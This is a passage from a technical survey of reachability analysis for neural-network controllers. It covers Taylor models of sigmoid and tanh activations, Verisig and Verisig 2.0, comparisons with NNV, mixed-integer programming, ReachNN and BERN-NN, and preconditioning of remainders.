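The coefficients of the next two derivatives are 1, 11, 11, 1 and 1, 26, 66, 26, 1, again with alternating signs. These are the Eulerian numbers. The number A(n, k) counts the orderings of 1, 2, …, n in which exactly k entries have a larger entry directly after them. For n = 3, the ordering 3 2 1 has no such entry, 1 2 3 has two, and each of the other four orderings has one, which gives the coefficients 1, 4, 1. The general formula is

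σ⁽ⁿ⁾ = Σ (−1)ᵏ A(n, k) sᵏ⁺¹(1 − s)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, …, n − 1.

The product rule explains why a counting problem gives the right coefficients. Differentiating sᵏ⁺¹(1 − s)ⁿ⁻ᵏ produces two terms of the next derivative, with factors k + 1 and −(n − k). Apart from the sign, the Eulerian numbers follow the same rule: A(n + 1, k) = (k + 1)A(n, k) + (n + 1 − k)A(n, k − 1). For example, A(4, 1) = 2·4 + 3·1 = 11.

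*A new approach to the logistic function with some applications* (Rządkowski, Głażewska and Sawińska, 2014) uses these derivatives to forecast where the growth of a product's sales will level off. It gives the derivative formula for any function that satisfies u′ = r(u − u₁)(u − u₂), such as tanh, where r = −1 and the roots are ±1. A verification program can store the Eulerian numbers once and use one row of them to evaluate a high-order derivative.

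Bounding the remainder requires a bound on a derivative over the interval Z. The derivative takes its largest and smallest values at the ends of Z or at a point inside where the next derivative is zero. Rządkowski and colleagues work out these zeros exactly for the derivatives up to the fifth. The fourth derivative, for example, vanishes at s = 1/2 and s = 1/2 ± √6/6. The third derivative therefore has a minimum of −1/8 at z = 0 and maxima of 1/24 at z ≈ ±2.29. Its absolute value never exceeds 1/8, so the order-2 remainder of a sigmoid is at most r³/48 when Z has half-width r.

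Ivanov and colleagues find the extrema analytically up to the fourth derivative, which is enough for Taylor models of order 3. For higher derivatives they use conservative numerical bounds.

### One neuron worked through

The 2020 article demonstrates the method on a system with two states, x₁ in [0, 0.1] and x₂ in [−0.1, 0.5]. The network receives one measurement y, with the Taylor model

y ∈ x₁ + 2x₁² + 3x₂² − 0.4x₁x₂ + [−0.01, 0.01],

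and consists of the single neuron σ(0.2y + 0.1). Bounding y term by term gives [−0.03, 0.884]. The neuron's input z = 0.2y + 0.1 then lies in Z = [0.094, 0.2768], which has midpoint c = 0.1854 and half-width 0.0914.

This interval is slightly too wide because x₁ and x₂ each occur several times in the polynomial. The exact range of the Taylor model of y is [−0.01, 0.86]. The Lagrange remainder depends on the cube of the interval's half-width, so using the exact range would shrink the remainder by about 14 per cent.

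At c the sigmoid has the value 0.5462, the first derivative 0.2479 and the second derivative −0.0229. The order-2 expansion is therefore

σ(z) ≈ 0.5462 + 0.2479(z − c) − 0.0115(z − c)².

The error of the second-order Taylor polynomial about c is σ‴(ξ)(z − c)³/6 for some ξ between c and z. To the right of c, the third derivative lies between −0.1208 and −0.1157, so the error is negative and at most 0.1208 × 0.0914³/6 ≈ 1.54 × 10⁻⁵ in size. Ivanov and colleagues give only this half of the calculation, and their bounds, taken literally, exclude the zero error at c. To the left of c, the third derivative reaches −0.1239 and the error is positive, up to 1.58 × 10⁻⁵. The remainder interval [−1.54 × 10⁻⁵, 1.58 × 10⁻⁵] therefore holds on all of Z. It is nearly as tight as possible, since the errors at the two ends of Z are within 2 per cent of these limits.

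The substitution adds far more error. The weight 0.2 and the sigmoid's slope of about 0.25 reduce the measurement's remainder of ±0.01 to ±0.0005, which is still about 30 times the error of the expansion. Squaring the polynomial creates terms up to degree four, and truncating those above degree two adds about [−0.00033, 0]. After rounding, the neuron's Taylor model is

0.5250 + 0.0500x₁ + 0.0995x₁² + 0.1499x₂² − 0.0200x₁x₂ + [−0.0009, 0.0006].

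The sigmoid's expansion accounts for only about 2 per cent of this remainder's width. A Taylor model of order 4 would avoid the truncation, but no order removes the error already in y. These inherited errors build up over many layers and control steps, and Verisig 2.0 added preconditioning and shrink wrapping to contain them.

### Four closed-loop tests

Ivanov and colleagues tested both versions on four simulated systems. The measurements date from 2018 to 2020 and faster tools have since appeared, so the results are useful mainly for comparing the two versions.

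The first system was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A car with a weak engine has to back up one hill to gain enough momentum for the opposite one. It earns 100 points for reaching the top and loses points for using the engine. Success usually means averaging at least 90 points over 100 random starts. Ivanov and colleagues proved in 2018 that the score is at least 90 from every starting position between −0.59 and −0.4. They could not prove this between −0.6 and −0.59, and a simulation from −0.6 scored 88, a failure that an average over random starts could easily hide.

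In the second test, a quadrotor drone had to stay within 0.32 metres of a planned path for 30 control steps. Its network chose one of eight fixed control actions at each step. When the computed set of states allowed more than one choice, Flow* had to follow each separately, so the number of cases could grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Ivanov and colleagues added a cruise controller in 2020. The car ahead brakes suddenly, and the controlled car must keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. The safe distance is 10 metres plus the distance the controlled car covers in 1.4 seconds at its current speed.

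In the hardest test, a small racing car had to turn right from one hallway into another without coming within 0.3 metres of a wall. Its network received 21 distance measurements from a laser scanner (LiDAR). A ray can hit different walls depending on where the car is, and each possibility again needs its own analysis. The proof assumes constant throttle and no sideways slip, the latter because Flow* did not support the arctangent in the slip formula.

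The racing network has 21 inputs, but all of them are functions of the car's position and heading. The Taylor models are polynomials in the system's few state variables, so adding LiDAR rays does not add polynomial variables. The test is therefore weak evidence about how the method handles networks with many independent inputs, where the number of terms becomes a problem.

Neither version could handle a whole set of initial states at once, so Ivanov and colleagues divided each set by hand and ran the tool on each piece. They left automatic splitting to future work. The table gives times per piece, and the integration times for the quadrotor come from the 2018 tests.

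| System | Hidden layers | Pieces | Integrating each neuron | Expanding each neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 × 16, sigmoid | 12 | mostly over 10 minutes | mostly about 30 seconds |
| Quadrotor | 2 × 20, tanh | 16 | 11 to 59 minutes | faster, by a smaller factor |
| Cruise control | 3 × 20, tanh | 20 | over 9 hours | about 25 minutes |
| Racing car | 2 × 64, tanh | 40 | over a day for some pieces | under an hour |

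The speedup was smaller for the quadrotor because the plant took up a larger share of the computation, and both versions handle the plant the same way. For cruise control, 20 pieces at 25 minutes each add up to more than eight hours on one processor, compared with more than a week with the older version.

The pieces were also small. For the racing car, each covered 5 millimetres of a 20-centimetre starting line. The Mountain Car pieces ranged in width from 0.005 to 0.03 because the network acts very differently from different starting points. Anyone repeating such a proof for another network may have to find a workable division by trial and error.

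In the cruise-control test, Ivanov and colleagues varied the uncertainty in the lead car's position and in the controlled car's speed. The true reachable sets hardly changed, but the computed sets grew much more with uncertainty in speed than with uncertainty in position. Their division into equal steps of position was therefore probably not the best one.

### Star sets

NNV, another tool for closed-loop systems, represents the network's possible outputs with star sets. A star set contains every point obtained by adding a weighted sum of fixed vectors to a fixed center, where the weights satisfy given linear inequalities. NNV calls CORA, a separate reachability tool, for the plant.

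Ivanov and colleagues compared NNV with the Taylor-model version of Verisig on the cruise controller. They adjusted both tools' time steps to make the running times roughly similar, though Verisig still took 50 to 100 per cent longer per piece. At the end of the five seconds, NNV's reachable set was more than three times as large as Verisig's when the lead car started between 90 and 91 metres, and twice as large when it started between 90 and 92. No other setting they tried made NNV's sets much tighter.

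They attribute the difference to NNV switching between one representation for the network and another for the plant. This is plausible, since Schilling and colleagues found that such conversions lose dependency information in every control cycle. However, the comparison covers only one system, and the developers of one of the two tools ran it. Both tools also overestimated the true reachable set considerably.

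### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer linear program maximises or minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. Ivanov and colleagues expressed a sigmoid in this form by bounding it above and below with functions made of about 100 straight pieces, which left an error of around 10⁻⁴ per neuron. Each piece needs a 0–1 variable to indicate whether the neuron's input falls in that piece's interval. Gurobi, a commercial solver, then searched for the largest and smallest network outputs. This approach cannot represent the plant's nonlinear differential equations, so the comparison covers only the networks.

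The comparison between Verisig and mixed-integer programming used Mountain Car networks with 2 to 10 layers of 16, 32, 64 or 128 neurons, and two-layer networks with 100 to 1,000 neurons per layer. On small networks, mixed-integer programming took about as long as the Taylor-model version of Verisig. As the networks became deeper, the running time of mixed-integer programming grew exponentially, while Verisig's grew linearly with the number of layers. The largest of the deep networks requires more than 100,000 binary variables in the mixed-integer program. Mixed-integer running times were also erratic. In the 2018 tests, for example, Gurobi, the mixed-integer solver, finished one nine-layer network much faster than the eight-layer one. Verisig's running time grew faster than linearly with width. Mixed-integer programming could sometimes solve even the widest networks, but Verisig was generally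 faster on them.

Larger input sets sharply slowed mixed-integer programming on the bigger networks but barely affected Verisig's running time. On the cruise-control network, most mixed-integer runs took more than an hour, and Ivanov and colleagues stopped some after 24 hours. The runs that finished had about ten times Verisig's error, partly because the solver received a separate interval for each input. The controlled car's speed affects both the speed input and the difference between the two cars' speeds, and separate intervals don't capture this dependence.

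Ivanov and colleagues use slightly different error measures for the two methods. They report the remainder of the output's Taylor model for Verisig, and how far the computed output range exceeds the sampled range for mixed-integer programming. The remainder excludes any slack from bounding the polynomial, so the comparison favours Verisig if the user needs only the output range. The remainder is more relevant for closed-loop analysis, which carries the polynomial into the next step. The comparisons also omit CROWN and DeepPoly, which need much less computation than mixed-integer programming.

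### Whether an exact answer is possible

Mixed-integer programming can always give an exact answer for a ReLU network with linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, because ReLU is made of two straight pieces. For sigmoid networks, Ivanov and colleagues proved that an exact algorithm exists if there is one hidden layer and certain exponentials of the biases and input limits are rational numbers. An exponential change of variables turns each neuron into a ratio of polynomials, and Alfred Tarski's procedure can decide statements about polynomials. A second hidden layer puts sigmoids inside the exponentials, so the substitution no longer works. For deeper networks, they showed that an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that the general question for sigmoid and tanh is equivalent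 to a question Tarski posed, still open in 2023, of whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that involves the exponential function. The difficulty is limited to exact answers, and Ivanov and colleagues point out that the problem becomes decidable at any depth if every constraint is relaxed by a small positive amount.

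## How the polynomial grows with depth, order and number of inputs

Verisig substitutes the polynomials of one layer into the expansions of the next and truncates the result each time. A controller with 12 inputs and three hidden layers of 64 neurons illustrates why it has to truncate. Twelve is the number of state variables in a common model of a quadrotor drone. Every activation in the controller has an expansion of degree 4.

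### Exact composition

Each first-layer neuron applies a polynomial of degree 4 to a weighted sum of the inputs, so its output has degree 4 in the inputs. A second-layer neuron raises sums of these polynomials to the fourth power, which gives degree 16, and the third layer gives degree 64. In general, if each of L hidden layers uses expansions of degree d, the final polynomial has degree d^L in the inputs. The output layer only forms weighted sums, so it leaves the degree unchanged.

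A dense polynomial of degree d in n variables has C(n + d, d) coefficients, one for every possible term of degree at most d. Each term corresponds to one way of dividing d units of exponent among the n variables and one extra slot for unused units. Each division corresponds to a row of d units and n dividers, and there are C(n + d, d) such rows.

With 12 inputs, the degree-64 polynomial for one output has up to C(76, 12) ≈ 3.1 × 10¹³ terms. Storing it would take about 250 terabytes. With two inputs, the same network gives at most 2,145 terms, and exact composition is easy.

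For a network with 12 inputs, truncation at order 4 limits each neuron's polynomial to 1,820 terms. The table gives the limits for other cases. The 72 inputs in the table are the variables that describe six quadrotors together, and the 784 inputs are the pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit.

| Variables | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 12 | 91 | 455 | 1,820 |
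| 72 | 2,701 | 67,525 | 1.3 million |
| 784 | 308,505 | 81 million | 16 billion |

In a closed-loop system, n is the number of variables in the initial state. This can be smaller than the number of network inputs, as in Verisig's racing car, whose network takes 21 distance measurements.

### What truncation costs

Two tanh neurons in a chain show where the discarded terms go. At order 3 each neuron has the polynomial x − x³/3. Substituting it into itself gives

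x − 2x³/3 + x⁵/3 − x⁷/9 + x⁹/81.

Truncation keeps x − 2x³/3 and moves the range of the other three terms into the remainder. On [−0.5, 0.5], bounding those terms one by one adds ±0.0113. The Lagrange remainder of a single order-3 expansion of tanh on this interval is ±0.0107, so truncation widens the remainder about as much as the expansion itself does. On [−1, 1], the discarded terms add ±0.457, about 40 times as much as on [−0.5, 0.5].

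Later layers then amplify the remainder. If every neuron in a layer has a remainder of ±r, a weighted sum of their outputs has a remainder of ±r times the sum of the absolute weights. For 64 weights of size 1/8, a typical starting value for a layer of this width, that factor is 8. A tanh neuron with slope near 1 leaves the remainder about the same size, so two further layers can multiply it by 64. The slope of a sigmoid is at most 1/4, which reduces the factor to about 2 per layer. The actual errors of 64 neurons would partly cancel in the sum, but interval widths always add.

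For the 12-input controller at order 4, truncation starts in the second layer if the inputs are plain variables, because the first layer's polynomials already have degree 4. After the first control step in a closed loop, the inputs are polynomials in the initial state, so truncation usually starts in the first layer.

### The work in one layer

Each layer first computes a weighted sum of 64 polynomials for each of its 64 neurons. Each polynomial has 1,820 coefficients, so this takes 64 × 64 × 1,820 ≈ 7.5 million multiplications.

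The activations come next. With u for the neuron's input minus the expansion point, the program evaluates the degree-4 expansion in nested form,

c₀ + u(c₁ + u(c₂ + u(c₃ + c₄u))),

which takes three products of polynomials. A full product of two 1,820-term polynomials multiplies 3.3 million pairs of terms. A truncated product needs only the pairs whose combined degree is at most 4. Such a pair amounts to a choice of exponents for 2n variables, so there are C(2n + d, d) of them, or 20,475 here. The three products for all 64 neurons take 3.9 million multiplications.

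The program must still bound the pairs it skips. It can do this without forming them by grouping each polynomial's terms by degree, bounding each group by an interval, and multiplying the intervals. This takes little computation but gives a somewhat wider remainder, because terms that would have cancelled in the full product no longer do.

For a layer of N neurons that follows another layer of N neurons, the main cost is therefore

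N²·C(n + d, d) + N(d − 1)·C(2n + d, d).

| Order | Terms per neuron | Pairs per product | Multiplications per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | none needed | 0.05 million |
| 2 | 91 | 325 | 0.4 million |
| 3 | 455 | 2,925 | 2.2 million |
| 4 | 1,820 | 20,475 | 11.4 million |
| 6 | 18,564 | 593,775 | 266 million |

At order 4 this takes one processor a fraction of a second. Neumaier gives a simpler estimate, in which the work is proportional to the number of terms and to the number of arithmetic operations in the function. For products of dense polynomials, his estimate omits a factor of at most 2^d, which stays bounded when the order is fixed. The omitted factor is about 11 in this case.

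The degree, the work and the number of terms in a Taylor model grow at different rates. The degree of the untruncated polynomial grows exponentially with depth. A program that truncates avoids this growth because it limits the polynomials in every layer to the same maximum size, so its work grows roughly in proportion to depth. Consistent with this, Ivanov and colleagues found that Verisig's running time rose linearly with the number of layers. The remainder can still grow exponentially with depth, however, so the bounds for a deep network may be quick to compute but too loose to be useful. For a fixed order, the number of terms per neuron does not depend on depth, but it grows combinatorially with the number of inputs n and the order d. At order 4 it is about n⁴/24 for large n, so doubling n multiplies the number of terms by about 16. If n and d rise together, the growth is exponential.

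### Sparse polynomials and small coefficients

Neumaier notes that storage and work may be much smaller for sparse problems, or for functions with a low degree in some variables. Neural networks seldom have this structure, because the first weight matrix normally makes each first-layer neuron depend on every input, so its powers contain nearly every possible term.

Many of the coefficients may be tiny. A program can drop every term whose absolute value stays below some threshold over the box and add that term's range to the remainder. With a threshold of 10⁻⁸, dropping 1,000 terms widens the remainder by at most 10⁻⁵ in each direction. This saves the most work when multiplying polynomials, because halving the number of terms in both factors leaves a quarter as many pairs to multiply.

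*Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) approximates a controller with four inputs and three hidden layers by a quadratic polynomial on a box with sides of 0.1. In absolute value, the linear coefficients are between 0.54 and 2.1, and all ten quadratic coefficients are below 0.001. The quadratic terms together contribute at most 0.0011 on this box, and the proven error of the approximation is 0.0178, so dropping them would remove 10 of the 15 terms and widen the error by about 6 per cent. The controller uses ReLU, which is piecewise linear, so quadratic terms may matter more for a sigmoid network.

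### Fitting one polynomial to the whole network

Dutta and colleagues fitted this polynomial to the network as a single function of its inputs, rather than composing layers, so the network's depth does not affect the polynomial's degree. The difficulty is proving a bound on how much the network's output can differ from the polynomial between the sample points.

Their method, which extends the tool Sherlock, starts by running the network on sampled inputs and fitting a polynomial by least squares, with a penalty on large coefficients. To favour low degrees, it can fit a linear function first, then fit a quadratic to the remaining error. This step takes little computation because a quadratic in 12 variables has 91 unknown coefficients, so a few hundred samples are enough.

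To bound the error, the program then divides the input box into smaller boxes and replaces the polynomial on each with a linear function, within a chosen tolerance. Next it uses mixed-integer programming to find the smallest and largest differences between the network and these linear pieces. Widening the range between them by the tolerance at both ends gives an interval I, and the fitted polynomial plus I is a Taylor model of the network. Flow* substitutes the current state into this model and continues with the plant.

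Dividing each side of a 12-dimensional box into ten would produce 10¹² pieces. Dutta and colleagues avoid this by writing the polynomial as a sum of polynomials in a few variables each. Each term of a quadratic contains at most two variables, so a quadratic in 12 inputs can be split into 66 parts, one for each pair of inputs. With 100 pieces per pair, the total is 6,600. However, the parts share the tolerance, so each needs a closer approximation.

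The method must still solve the mixed-integer program, which can take exponential time in the number of neurons. For a controller with 500 neurons in two hidden layers, solving it took 93 per cent of the running time. Dutta and colleagues tested only ReLU networks. They write that the method extends to other activations through piecewise linear approximation, but this adds many integer variables. When Ivanov and colleagues tried mixed-integer programming, they used about 100 pieces for each sigmoid.

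In a closed-loop model of a cart with a rotating mass, Flow* failed after two control steps when given only the network's output range, but completed all 20 with the quadratic fit. Dutta and colleagues used quadratics in all their tests, including one with 17 state variables, where the initial box was at most 0.01 wide in any direction. They list large initial sets as a main limitation because these either cause large errors or require higher-degree polynomials.

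Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, fit a Bernstein polynomial instead, and their method handles sigmoid, tanh and ReLU, even mixed in one network. For a function f on [0, 1], the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

B(x) = Σ f(k/d)·C(d, k)·xᵏ(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, …, d.

A Bernstein polynomial of degree d in one input needs only the function's values at d + 1 equally spaced points. With n inputs the points form a grid, so degree d in each input requires (d + 1)ⁿ runs of the network. At degree 3, that is 16 runs for two inputs and 16.8 million for 12. For sigmoid and tanh networks, Huang and colleagues chose degree 3 per input with two inputs, degree 2 with three and degree 1 with four.

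The error bound relies on the network's Lipschitz constant K, which means that moving the input by some distance changes the output by at most K times that distance. The Bernstein polynomial has the same Lipschitz constant. The program divides the box into cells and compares the network with the polynomial at the centre of each. Moving from the centre to another point of the cell changes each function by at most K times half the cell's diagonal, so the error anywhere in the cell is at most the error at the centre plus K times the full diagonal.

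To keep this second part below δ on a box with sides of length w, the program needs Kw√n/δ cells along each side, or (Kw√n/δ)ⁿ in total. Huang and colleagues give an example with a pendulum on a cart, four inputs and w = 0.05. The computed K was 874.5 for the original controller and 14.7 for a retrained one. For δ = 0.01, the original controller requires 8,745 cells per side, or about 6 × 10¹⁵ samples in total, while the retrained one requires 147 per side, or about 470 million samples.

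Depth still affects the amount of computation through K. The program bounds the Lipschitz constant of each layer and multiplies the results, so the bound can grow exponentially with the number of layers even if the network's output varies slowly. The resulting error bounds are loose. On one two-input system, Huang and colleagues observed errors of around 10⁻⁴ at sampled points for the sigmoid and tanh networks, but could only prove error bounds of about 0.02. They acknowledge that the method may be too inefficient when there are many inputs.

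The samples are independent, so a graphics processor can evaluate them in parallel. Fan, Huang and colleagues did this in the tool ReachNN*, which ran 7 to 422 times faster than the original ReachNN. But if each side of the grid has 100 cells, each new input multiplies the number of samples by at least 100, so even a 422-fold speedup offsets only one added input. ReachNN* can also retrain the controller to lower its Lipschitz constant, as in the pendulum example. The proof then applies to the new controller, so the user has to deploy that one.

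### Bernstein polynomials layer by layer

*BERN-NN* (Fatnassi and Yamamoto, 2022) returns to composition but uses Bernstein form throughout and runs the calculations on a GPU. The main advantage of this form is that it makes ranges easy to bound, because a polynomial on a box lies between its smallest and largest Bernstein coefficients. For example, x² − x on [0, 1] has the degree-2 coefficients 0, −1/2 and 0, so its range lies within [−1/2, 0]. The true range is [−1/4, 0], while bounding the two terms separately gives the wider interval [−1, 1].

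BERN-NN computes separate upper and lower polynomials for each neuron. It works only for ReLU, which is convex. The Bernstein polynomial of a convex function never lies below the function, so it is an upper bound without an added error term. The gap between the polynomial and ReLU is largest at 0, where ReLU is 0, so subtracting the polynomial's value there gives a lower bound. On [−1, 1] at degree 2, the upper bound is (x + 1)²/4 and the lower bound is (x + 1)²/4 − 1/4. The sigmoid and tanh change from convex to concave at 0, so this method fails for them and a program would need an explicit error bound.

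BERN-NN does not truncate its polynomials by default, so their degree grows exponentially with depth. It also limits the degree in each variable separately, so its arrays include terms of much higher total degree. With n inputs and degree D per variable, an array has (D + 1)ⁿ entries. For the 12-input controller with degree-2 activations, each bound on a neuron takes 3¹² ≈ 531,000 entries in the first layer, 5¹² ≈ 244 million in the second and 9¹² ≈ 2.8 × 10¹¹ in the third. A setting replaces the polynomials with ones of degree 1 per variable after a chosen number of layers. This reduces each array to 2¹² = 4,096 entries but loses most of the curvature.

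Fatnassi and Yamamoto found that the running time for networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons rose roughly linearly up to seven inputs and faster after that. They also report that time grows almost linearly with depth, but they tested this with only two inputs. With two inputs, even five hidden layers need arrays of only 33² = 1,089 entries, so the result is weak evidence about networks with many inputs. Width had a larger effect. On controllers with three inputs and two hidden layers, going from 20 to 100 neurons per layer raised the average time from 1.15 to 41.7 seconds, a factor of 36. The number of operations in the weighted sums grows with the square of the width, which would account for a factor of 25.

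The extra degree was often worthwhile for these small networks. BERN-NN was tested on six controllers with two to four inputs, and in all but one case it gave tighter bounds than alpha-CROWN, a version of CROWN with adjustable slopes.

### Getting more from a low order

Each extra degree adds so many terms when there are many inputs that a better polynomial of the same degree can help more than raising the degree. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) replace each activation's Taylor polynomial with one that matches the function at Chebyshev points, which lie closer together near the ends of the interval. This keeps the largest error over the interval close to the smallest possible for that degree. The table gives the largest error for the sigmoid on [−4, 4], where the Taylor series diverges near the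 ends. The last column gives the number of terms in a dense polynomial with 12 variables.

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev | Terms, 12 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 | 1,820 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 | 125,970 |

Doubling the degree multiplies the number of terms by 69. It makes the Taylor polynomial less accurate and barely improves the Bernstein polynomial, but it reduces the Chebyshev error by a factor of 17.

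Xie and Alanwar also prove that a Taylor polynomial of high degree N can keep its error below τ only if the interval's half-width is at most about R·τ^(1/N), where R is the radius of convergence. For the sigmoid centred at 0, with R = π and τ = 10⁻⁶, they measured a largest half-width of 1.42 at degree 16. A dense polynomial of that degree in 12 variables has 30 million terms. Chebyshev polynomials can cover intervals of any width, but the degree they need grows about linearly with the width. The choice of polynomial affects only the error in approximating each activation. The program still cuts every result back to a fixed total degree, so truncation error remains.

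Other recent work uses sparsity in the network. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) bounds an output by using sums of squares of polynomials to prove that the bound minus the output is never negative. If each neuron shares inputs with at most one other, the problem splits into blocks of one or two neurons, and a low-degree certificate for each block is enough. A fully connected layer violates this condition because all its neurons share all inputs.

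DiffReach, the tool from *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, runs on graphics processors and keeps only a constant, the linear terms and, optionally, products of time with each variable. For 72 state variables, this requires about 10,600 coefficients for the whole state, while a full quadratic model would need about 200,000. At any fixed time, the polynomial is linear in the initial state, so all nonlinear dependence on that state goes into the remainder. For the neural network, DiffReach uses CROWN with equal upper and lower slopes, which produces an order-1 Taylor model.

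Computing reachable sets for six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables took only 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for one quadrotor with 12. In the position coordinates, the computed sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the range of 100,000 simulations. Long runs were harder because the remainder has more steps in which to grow. When the time horizon for a quadrotor with a neural controller was five times longer than in the main tests, 42 per cent of the runs were unstable, with computed sets that could become infinitely large. Splitting the initial set along the roll, pitch and yaw angles reduced this to 24 per cent.

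## Verisig 2.0: preconditioning and shrink wrapping

A Taylor model's remainder can grow at every layer and control step, even when the program keeps the polynomial small. Berz and Makino invented two ways to slow this growth in solvers for differential equations. Preconditioning changes the coordinates in which the program computes, and shrink wrapping absorbs the remainder into the polynomial. *Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) adapted both to sigmoid and tanh networks.

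### How a neuron enlarges the remainder

A neuron's weighted sum z adds its inputs' remainders, each scaled by the absolute value of its weight, and the activation σ then rescales the total.

Write z = p + e, where p is the polynomial part of z and the error e lies in the remainder J. The second-order expansion of the activation about a point a is

σ(z) = σ(a) + σ′(a)(z − a) + ½σ″(a)(z − a)² + an error in I_σ.

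Substituting p + e for z and collecting the terms without e gives the neuron's polynomial before truncation:

σ(a) + σ′(a)(p − a) + ½σ″(a)(p − a)².

The terms with e go into the remainder, along with I_σ:

[σ′(a) + σ″(a)·B(p − a)]·J + ½σ″(a)·J² + I_σ.

Ivanov and colleagues start from the correct expansion, but their final formulas omit a factor of ½ in both the polynomial and the remainder. A program that used their printed polynomial would enclose the wrong function.

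The expression in square brackets is the factor by which the activation multiplies the old remainder. For a sigmoid with a = 1 and p in [0, 2], it lies between 0.106 and 0.288. The formula gives tighter bounds when written in powers of p − a than in powers of p. Ivanov and colleagues use powers of p, which separates terms that partly cancel. The factor then rises to 0.47, even with the missing ½ restored.

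Even with a factor below 1, the weighted sums can make the remainder grow from layer to layer. A larger remainder also widens the neuron's input range Z, which in turn widens the Lagrange remainder I_σ, so growth can be slow at first and then very fast.

Xie and Alanwar observed this on TORA, a cart with a rotating mass and a sigmoid controller, when they made the starting set 82 times as wide as the published one. Through step 5, the widths of the Taylor polynomial sets and their Chebyshev sets differed by at most a factor of 1.1. The ratio reached 1.7 at step 7 and 3.6 at step 9. At step 10 the Taylor set was 196 wide, which they counted as divergence, while the Chebyshev set stayed within 16.

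### Preconditioning

Makino and Berz, in *Recent Advances in the Validated Integration of ODEs*, describe preconditioning as a coordinate transformation in which a Taylor model becomes a composition of two models. The right model takes the original variables and holds the accumulated errors, and the left model maps the right model's output to the current state. Neher and colleagues prove that a solver needs to integrate only the left model, so the old errors do not pass through the new calculations.

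For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], with a remainder of ±0.01 in each coordinate, and every step rotates the set by 45 degrees. Without preconditioning, the wrapping effect enlarges the remainder to ±0.16 after eight rotations. With preconditioning, the program stores the set as Q(x + e), where e is in the original remainder box, and multiplies only the matrix Q by each new rotation. After eight rotations, Q is the identity again and the remainder is still ±0.01.

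Each step introduces a new error, which the program has to express in the coordinates of the right model. This widens each error only once, by a factor of at most √2. If each of the eight steps adds an error of ±0.0001, the errors total ±0.00097. Without preconditioning, they would grow to ±0.0036.

Most maps also stretch or shear the set, so their matrix M is not a pure rotation. QR factorisation splits M into a product QR, where R has zeros below its diagonal. The columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, so Q only rotates or reflects. The program keeps Q in the left model and moves R to the right one. Neher and colleagues do this for a matrix with rows (0.0505, 0.0050) and (0.0095, 0.0505). Here Q is a rotation by about 11 degrees, and R has rows (0.0514, 0.0143) and (0, 0.0487).

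The older parallelepiped method keeps all of M on the left. *On the Blunting Method in Verified Integration of ODEs* (Nedialkov, Jackson and Neher, 2016) says this suits pure rotations, but otherwise the matrices tend to become nearly singular after a few steps. Expressing new errors in the right model's coordinates then means multiplying them by an inverse with huge entries. The QR method avoids this because the inverse of Q is its transpose Qᵀ, whose entries never exceed 1 in size. The paper calls the QR method the most successful general scheme so far, but cites an example where it fails badly.

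The left model is valid only on a certain box, so the right model's values must stay inside that box. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) includes this condition in a proof format for reachability calculations, where each time step has a preconditioned Taylor model.

### Preconditioning a network layer

Verisig 2.0 applies the same factorisation to the vector of neuron inputs in each layer:

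1. It rescales the variables so that each ranges over [−1, 1]. If a variable had a half-width of 0.1, its linear coefficient shrinks by a factor of 10 and its quadratic coefficient by a factor of 100, so the linear terms usually dominate.
2. It splits the Taylor models of the inputs into constants c, a linear part Mx, higher-order terms N(x) and remainders I.
3. It factors M = QR and writes the inputs as c + Qv, where v = Rx + QᵀN(x) + QᵀI.
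4. It expands each neuron's activation as a polynomial in v.
5. It substitutes the Taylor model of v and obtains the layer's outputs as Taylor models in x.

The last step of the algorithm in the Verisig 2.0 paper has I instead of QᵀI. This is probably a misprint, because the resulting bound could be invalid. For example, if one input has a remainder of ±0.01, the other has none, and Q rotates by 45 degrees, the printed version allows the first input an error of only ±0.0071.

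The program repeats the factorisation at every layer because coordinates that suit one layer do not suit the next. Each weight matrix rotates and shears the set again, and the activations scale different neurons by different slopes. Ivanov and colleagues note that if the program instead left the layers as a chain of composed models, most of the variation would stay in the right-most model, and preconditioning would help less after the first layer.

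Recomposing the model can widen its remainder. For example, if two neuron inputs are 0.3x₁ + 0.3x₂ and −0.3x₁ + 0.3x₂, each with a remainder of ±0.01, then Q is a 45-degree rotation. Multiplying the remainder by Qᵀ gives ±0.0141, and multiplying it by Q on the way back gives ±0.02, even though the two rotations cancel. In a layer of 64 neurons, each change of coordinates can widen a remainder by a factor of up to 8. Symbolic remainders, which POLAR uses, avoid this widening by multiplying the matrices together before applying them to the interval.

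When Neher and colleagues recompose their example once, as a check, one of the two remainders nearly doubles in width. Their integration keeps the two models separate, but after two steps its remainders are still up to 2.7 times as wide as those without preconditioning. The benefit appears only after several steps. DiffReach, the 2026 tool from *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, also changes coordinates once per time step and stores the link to the initial state separately.

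It is unclear how much preconditioning helps within a single layer. Ivanov and colleagues expect it to tighten B(p), the interval bound on a neuron's polynomial input. But for a linear polynomial on [−1, 1]ⁿ, adding the absolute values of the coefficients gives the exact range, so a rotation cannot improve the bound on the dominant linear terms. Ivanov and colleagues report no tests with preconditioning or shrink wrapping switched off.

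### Shrink wrapping

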